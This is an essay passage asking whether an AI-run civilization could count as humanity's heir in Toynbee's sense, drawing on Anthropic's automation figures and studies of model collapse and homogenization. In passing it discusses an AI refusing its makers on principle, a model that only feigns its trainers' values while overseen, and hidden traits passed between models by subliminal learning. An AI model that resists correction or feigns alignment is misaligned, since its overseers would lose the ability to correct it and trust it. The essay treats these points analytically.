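Faggella's definition of a worthy successor includes a kind of consent, since "you" must gladly prefer that the AI take charge, but the definition does not specify who "you" are. A biologist at the New York event expected that only a select group of people would survive a merger with AI, and Samuel thinks the average person would find the group's answers repugnant. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, told Jacobin that Page and Sutton were playing dice with humanity's future. Sutton observes that most people have never had much say over atom bombs or governments, but people usually regard that as a fault in those arrangements.

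Sutton also says that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026) supports him on this point. It discusses when a changed AI system still counts as the same party to an agreement, and applies the same reasoning to institutions and biological lineages. Keeping the earlier system's parameters, dispositions or records does not determine whether a descendant continues it; somebody has to decide to recognise it as a continuation. Heirs have often made that decision for themselves, as Charlemagne's court did about Rome. If AIs replaced humanity entirely, nobody else would be left to make it.

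## Whether an AI-run civilization could be affiliated to ours

Toynbee judged affiliation by what had happened between two civilizations, not by what the later one believed about its ancestors. He called the West affiliated to the Greco-Roman world on those grounds, whatever Charlemagne's scholars thought. He never considered machines as successors, and no scholar seems to have applied his idea of affiliation to them. You On AI's *Arnold Toynbee*, a page on a popular website, uses some of his terms, such as "futurism" for the uncritical embrace of change in the AI age. Anyone asking whether an AI-run civilization could be a successor therefore has to reason from the *Study* itself, with no specialist literature to check the reasoning against.

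No AI-run civilization exists. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in August 2026, by the AI company Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision.

### The signs, one at a time

Most of Toynbee's signs describe a society that fails and another that forms in the ruins, but AI could come to run a society whose science and industry were still growing, simply because it did the work better. There would then be no time of troubles before the handover, though a pessimist willing to look far enough back could usually find one. In the 1930s Toynbee already regarded the Fascist and Nazi war-bands as barbarians whom the West had bred itself, so a historian with his outlook could date the West's troubles from 1914 and treat AI as a late arrival.

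No universal state exists either, though one could come late and from outside. By Toynbee's count, fifteen of the twenty civilizations that had broken down passed through a universal state, and foreigners built several of them. The Ottomans built one in the Orthodox Christian world, the Mongols and then the Manchus in China, and the Mughals and then the British in India. An AI that brought the whole world under one administration would resemble these foreign-built states more than it would resemble Rome.

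AI differs most from the carriers of Roman culture in how it would fare during an interregnum. A monk needed sheepskin, ink and a teacher to copy a book, and the book could then lie unread for centuries. AI exists only in hardware that somebody has to repair and replace, as OUPblog points out. If chip factories and power stations stopped for fifty years, the AIs would probably disappear while the parchment survived. So an AI-run civilization could hardly arise after a collapse as deep as Rome's. It would have to grow up inside a working society and overlap with it, as Quigley's offshoots did.

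An AI succession would involve no barbarian migration, because AIs come from inside the society. The homeland could shift from cities to data centres or eventually into space, but this would be weak evidence, since a shift of homeland was the least regular of Toynbee's signs of affiliation. Toynbee held that the Church caused affiliation, so the case for an AI successor depends on whether something comparable is forming in our own society.

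### What could do the work of the Church

AI models are the obvious candidate for the role the Church played after Rome, since developers train them on a large part of what people have written. They contain far more of our culture than any monastery library contained of Rome's. But the Church also led people and won their loyalty, and a model that answers questions about Homer is closer to a library with a very good librarian than to a church.

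Institutions could also pass gradually from human to AI staff. Anthropic is an early example. According to Business Today, the company rates its research work on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works entirely by itself. At level 4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Less than 1 per cent of the work was at that level in February 2026. By August, about 30,000 agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, were working at once on the company's main internal platform. Software checked their actions in advance, and about fifty urgent cases a week went to human reviewers.

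These figures come from the company, which acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. METR, an outside research group that has since looked at the company's internal data, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. People still run the company, but AI systems are learning its work from the inside, much as provincial nobles learned to be bishops.

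If this continued until AIs held every post, the result might be a continuation of our civilization rather than a new one affiliated to it. Historians usually say a civilization has continued when its offices, laws and records stay in use while the people running them change, as in Constantinople or in China between the Han and the Tang. The Church mattered in Toynbee's account because it stood apart from the failing state and could survive it, whereas an AI-staffed ministry would be part of the old state.

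A shared moral code is a more interesting candidate. Developers already train models to follow written principles, and people would recognise many of these, such as honesty, as their own. In Toynbee's account, the Roman government required a rite in honour of the emperor. Most people performed it as a matter of course, but Toynbee thought the cult had little hold on anybody's heart. Christians died rather than take part, and their religion, which spread without the government's help, outlived the Empire. So far, a code that a company gives its model has more in common with the emperor's cult.

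People can make a moral code their own even when they learned it from those who held power over them. Enslaved Africans in the Americas adopted Christianity, the religion of the people who had enslaved them. Toynbee found this astonishing and credited missionaries such as John G. Fee and Peter Claver, not the overseer with a Bible in one hand and a whip in the other. Black preachers later used the same religion to condemn slavery, against the people who had taught it to them. The corresponding evidence for an AI would be that it kept following a principle after its developers stopped rewarding it for doing so, or when they ordered it not to. A model that always obeyed would give no sign of having inherited a morality. But people who want to keep AI under control have good reason to fear a model that refuses its makers on principle, because it may be impossible to correct if the principle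 is wrong.

### Proletarians, barbarians, believers

AI systems are "in but not of" human society, which is Toynbee's definition of a proletariat, but they do not clearly meet a further test he set. He held that a proletarian is marked by "being disinherited from his ancestral place in society" and by the resentment that follows, rather than by poverty or humble birth. He counted exiled Greek aristocrats who became mercenaries as members of the internal proletariat, just as he did slaves. AIs have no earlier position to lose, and nobody knows whether they can resent anything.

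The people AI displaces fit the role of Toynbee's proletariat much better. A translator whose profession had gone would belong to it even with a comfortable pension. In his scheme, the AI-run order would then be the universal state, the last phase of the old civilization. The new civilization would come later, out of a religion or movement among the people whom that order had alienated. The successor in Toynbee's sense would therefore be human, and the machines would correspond to the Roman emperors.

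AI could fit Toynbee's idea of an external proletariat in one respect. Toynbee thought that a growing civilization charms its neighbours, who imitate its art and customs. When it declines and relies on force, they reject its culture but keep copying its techniques of industry and war to defend themselves against it. A hostile AI that had mastered our engineering and cared nothing for our values would resemble these neighbours. But the barbarians had homelands, languages, gods and poems of their own before they crossed the frontier, whereas AIs have no independent society and everything they know at the start comes from our civilization.

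AIs could not easily fill the church's role either. The Franks became heirs of Rome by joining a community whose members shared rites, obeyed bishops and hoped for salvation. A model can explain the creed in Latin without belonging to any such community. Toynbee wrote in passing that "a religion has no dwelling-place on Earth except in human souls". On that premise, AIs could preserve texts as the monastery libraries did, but could not carry on a religion as the Church did. Readers who don't share this religious premise may want a different reason for excluding machines. A community that admitted both people and AIs, and held them to the same rules, would be a harder case.

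### What models keep, flatten and lose

AI models keep a great deal of what people wrote down, but much less of what nobody recorded. They can parse a sentence of Cicero or explain why a Roman who sold a lame ox had to take it back. But most of the world's seven thousand or so languages have little text online, and a potter's feel for clay isn't written down at all. The medieval West learned much of its farming, building and family life from people who lived side by side, and text is a poor substitute for that contact.

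Models also lose some of the variety in the culture they keep. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each. Most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. People who write with AI may lose variety too. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write short pieces, with or without an AI suggesting the next words. With the suggestions, the Indians wrote more like the Americans, even about their own food and festivals. Both studies tested particular models on short tasks, and users can ask for other styles, so developers may be able to correct this loss of variety. Until they do, an AI that continued human culture would continue some people's culture much more faithfully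 than others'.

A civilization whose AIs learned mainly from other AIs would also risk losing or distorting what it inherited. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on encyclopaedia articles, trained the next version on its output, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first. Given a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth version produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Toynbee describes a similar distortion in coins. A British coin from the last century BC looks like a caricature of its Macedonian original because its makers were copying from so far away.

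*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models avoid this damage if each generation trains on the original human text as well as the new machine text. Medieval scholars did much the same when they corrected a recent manuscript against an older one. AIs that depended on human text in this way would have a practical reason to preserve it. That reason would weaken if, as Sutton expects, later AIs learned mostly from their own experience.

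Models can also pass on traits that nobody chose. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. The effect mostly vanished when the two models had not started from the same base. A line of AIs could therefore develop preferences that have no source in human culture, and a person who read the training text would not notice them. Such a line would be a good example of Spengler's claim that later peoples fill old forms with a life of their own.

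### Four possible futures

Whether an AI-run civilization counts as an heir depends on what happens to people and on which theory we use. The table shows how the main positions apply to four outcomes.

| Outcome | Toynbee | Spengler | Those who count only carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People remain and share institutions with AI | The same civilization, unless it first broke down and a new one formed | The late West goes on, with one more machine | Nearly everything crosses, with no gap |
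| People remain without power, and AI continues their culture | A universal state under alien rulers; a successor might later form among the people | People who live on without a history | Much crosses, partly through families and partly through machines |
| People are gone, and AI uses their culture | Not affiliated as he defined a society | No inheritance, only old forms in new use | A large inheritance, rich in texts and poor in crafts and customs |
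| People are gone, and only archives remain | No successor | A dead Culture | Nothing crosses until somebody can read the archives |

Spengler denied inheritance between Cultures in every case, so his column hardly changes and his theory is of little use for choosing between futures. He would probably have seen nothing new in the first outcome, since he had already written in the second volume of his book that Western man had become the slave of his own creation, the machine. A reader may still share his doubt that a machine that repeats our words means what we meant by them.

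The second outcome has the closest historical parallels. Toynbee observed that foreigners who built a universal state often kept the old ruling class on as staff. Chinese scholars served the Manchus, and Greek officials served the Ottomans. He thought these men had still sunk into the internal proletariat, and that they knew how much they had lost despite keeping their posts. Human managers and judges who sign an AI's decisions might be in the same position.

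Toynbee also thought that people come to resent alien rule over time. They accept it at first because it ends a period of disorder, but later generations don't remember the disorder and notice only that the rulers are foreign. He contrasted British India with the Roman Empire, which the Alexandrian poet Claudian praised in AD 400 as a mother to the peoples it had conquered. He thought the Chinese hated the Mongols because they had a trace of foreign culture, and long tolerated the Manchus because they had none. This explanation is too simple, since Chinese rebels denounced the Manchus as foreigners from the 1640s to the Taiping war of the 1850s. But if he was even partly right, it would matter a great deal whose culture the AIs had learned, since rule by a machine with American habits might feel native in California and foreign in Kerala.

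In the third outcome, those who judge affiliation by counting carriers would find the most to count, but they would have to be careful about what they included. Toynbee shows how far an idea can travel on its own. Babylonian astrology outlived Babylonia, spread through the Greek world, and still had official practitioners at the courts of Peking and Istanbul in modern times, yet nobody would call the Ottomans a Babylonian successor on that account. Similar knowledge can also arise separately. When explorers found intensive farming in the interior of Papua in the 1930s, Toynbee concluded that the farmers must have acquired it from some unidentified civilization, but archaeologists later found that New Guinea's highlanders had developed farming independently thousands of years ago. An AI that worked out the laws of motion from its own experiments would likewise know what Newton knew without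 having inherited it from him.

In the fourth outcome, nobody is left to inherit. Toynbee thought that the Pyramids would probably stand for hundreds of thousands of years and might outlast humanity, testifying to their builders in a world with "no longer human minds to read their message". He gave Egyptian civilization neither parent nor child, so he evidently thought that a civilization's monuments could last almost for ever even if it left no heir. Digital archives are much more fragile than the Pyramids and harder to read, since a reader would need to work out the file formats as well as the languages. A later species or a visiting intelligence might manage it and learn a good deal about us, but that would not make it our successor, just as modern Egyptologists are not successors of the Fourth Dynasty.

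### Whether the heirs had to be human

Toynbee ended his search for the right unit of history by describing a society as "a certain grouping of humanity". He did not defend the word "humanity" because he had no reason to. Everyone who joined any of his successor societies was human, and in the cases where we have good evidence, many were descended from the old society's people or had learned its ways from them. Read literally, the definition excludes a civilization of machines. But Toynbee wrote it with only human cases in mind, so it does not settle whether widening it would be wrong.

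The condition may be accidental, partly because Toynbee himself argued against relying on ancestry. He denied that race explains the rise of civilizations, and he treated the Franks as having joined by conversion. He also pointed out that some other mammals have a social life of a kind, and that our ancestors could only have become human inside a society, so the simplest societies must be older than our species. On his account, social life has already passed once from one kind of creature to another.

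But that passage was very different from a handover to machines. It took an extremely long time, every generation raised the next, and neither kind of member ever looked back at the extinction of the other. The example shows that a society can outlast a change in the nature of its members, but not that it can outlast their replacement by something they built.

Shared human experience probably also helped one civilization inherit from another. Medieval buyers understood the Roman rule about defective animals because they too bought oxen and disliked being cheated. Christian promises about death moved the Franks because they too faced death. Much of what passed between civilizations made sense to the people who received it because they also got hungry, fell ill, had children and buried their parents. An AI would receive complete texts about these things, but they might still describe troubles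 it did not share. Spengler exaggerated the distance between Greeks and Germans, but the distance between humans and an AI may be as great as the one he described.

None of this proves that only humans could be heirs. The Franks learned Christianity from people they lived among, and they kept it when Rome had no power to make them. A more general condition, which would not require the newcomers to be human, is that they lived among the old society's members, came to value some of what those members valued, and went on valuing it when nobody could compel them. AIs already meet the first part of this condition to some degree. Nobody knows how to check the rest, since a model that shares its trainers' values and one that has merely learned to please them may behave alike while the trainers are in charge. An AI civilization that outlived humanity might be a true successor, but people could not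 confirm this in advance.

### Descent is not permission

Even if an AI-run civilization turned out to be affiliated to ours, the people who lived through the change might still have opposed it and suffered from it, as many did in the historical cases. Charlemagne fought the Saxons for some thirty years and made refusal of baptism punishable by death. The Saxons were forced into Western civilization, but by 962, when the Saxon king Otto I became emperor in Rome, Saxony was as much a part of it as Francia was.

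Suffering is built into Toynbee's theory. The Church grew among the conquered and the enslaved, including people whom Roman owners, as Toynbee describes it, deported and worked to death on distant plantations. Without the conquered and enslaved, Western civilization as he described it would not have existed. He did not think this excused the owners, and it doesn't, because tracing the West back to those plantations explains where it came from without justifying what was done there.

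The language of inheritance makes it easy to confuse being an heir with having a right to the property, because in ordinary life the two usually go together. Toynbee, considering whether a new church might one day follow the modern West, described its role as that of "executor and residuary legatee", the person who carries out a will and the person who receives whatever is left. Humanity has made no will, and even where there is one, the law does not let an heir kill to inherit sooner. In 1889 the highest court of New York, in *Riggs v. Palmer*, refused an inheritance to a young man who had poisoned his grandfather, although nobody doubted that he was the grandson or that the will named him.

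Conversely, an AI that had received very little from human culture might still govern a city well, with its residents' agreement. It would matter whether the residents understood the arrangement, had other choices and could end it, but the AI's lack of ancestry would not be a good objection.

Those conditions are easiest to meet while people and AIs share institutions, because people can still vote, strike, sue or switch a system off. If people survived but had no power, an AI could ask for their consent, but a refusal would change nothing. If people were gone, AIs could study the records they left to find out what they would have wanted, but the AIs would be judging their own case.
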